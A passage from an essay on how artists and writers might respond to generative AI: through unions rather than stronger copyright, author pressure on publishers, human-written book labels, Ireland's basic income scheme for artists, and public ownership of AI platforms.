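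Clarissou's best evidence is that a fundraising campaign against AI image generators planned to lobby in Washington alongside the Copyright Alliance, whose members include Disney, Netflix and Getty. Large companies like these have used copyright against small artists for years, for example over fan art, and small artists can seldom afford to sue when a company copies them. Clarissou does not reject copyright entirely. An illustrator who keeps the rights to a picture and licenses it for one use is better off than one who signs all the rights away. The essay proposes winning such terms through unions, along with limits on employers' use of AI.

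Clarissou's advice on bargaining suits a game studio's staff artist better than a freelancer who paints book covers for a dozen publishers, because American law makes it risky for the freelancer to follow. She may rely on copyright because it is her only protection, whatever she thinks about her class position.

Parker and Goldenfein also want artists to make their claims as workers. They cite Xiyin Tang, a law professor at UCLA, who argues that intellectual property law already works as a highly abusive kind of labor law. Minimum standards and collective bargaining would put artists in a stronger position than a market in which labels set the terms.

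The screenwriters' contract supports this view, but it also shows that labor and property are hard to separate. The WGA won by withholding labor, but what it protected included separated rights, which are very close to property. It also preserved its legal claims over training. Screenwriters gained from letting their union decide what happened to some of their rights in a script. The risk that both essays describe is greatest when artists support stronger copyright and let a studio or label collect the money.

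### Refusal by publishers and readers

Writers without a union can still put pressure on the companies that need their books. Michigan Public's *Authors petition publishers to curtail their use of AI* (2025) reported on an open letter in which more than 70 authors, including Dennis Lehane, Gregory Maguire and Lauren Groff, asked publishers to pledge never to release books created by machines. The writers also asked for protection for editors, audiobook narrators and others who work on books, who have less leverage than famous authors.

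A pledge is weak because it requires a publisher to give up savings that its rivals may keep. Pressure works best on organizations that depend on the goodwill of the people complaining. 404 Media reported that a chapter of the Romance Writers of America planned a workshop on writing romances with AI, and that the program disappeared from its website after authors objected. A large publisher with thousands of authors can wait for the anger to pass more easily than a chapter that depends on its members can.

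Refusing generative AI also takes a lot of work. The founder of Bards and Sages, a small publisher that had been in business for 22 years, told 404 Media that a flood of AI-generated submissions was the "final straw." Somebody has to read such submissions to reject them, and software that claims to detect AI writing misses some of it and flags some human writing. Readers who want to avoid generated books depend on labels, and in 2025 the Authors Guild began letting authors certify their books as human-written. Labels only help with customers who care how a book was made, and they don't help people who used to write product descriptions.

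### Public support

Ireland has tried paying artists directly. In 2022 it began a pilot that gave 2,000 artists and other creative workers €325 a week, or €16,900 a year, at a total annual cost of about €34 million. Recipients were chosen by lottery from about 8,200 eligible applicants, which allowed researchers to compare them with a group of applicants who had missed out. Recipients spent more time on their art and were less likely to go without basic necessities. In October 2025 the government announced that it would make the scheme permanent.

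The payment does not depend on owning a copyright or having an employer, so it can reach beginners whom neither licensing nor union contracts cover. But three out of four eligible applicants got nothing, and a later government can cut the budget. A basic income also does not change the market for commissions. Some recipients can afford to turn down a $200 correction job, but others may accept it because the state now covers their rent, in which case part of the subsidy goes to the publisher.

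Parker and Goldenfein also want generative AI platforms, and the data stores behind them, to become public utilities run in the public interest, like water, libraries or the BBC. A public owner would have no shareholders to enrich and could direct some of the income to artists. It would still have to decide which artists to pay and how much, the same problem they find so hard to solve under licensing. But it could at least make that decision openly, and artists could vote against the people responsible.
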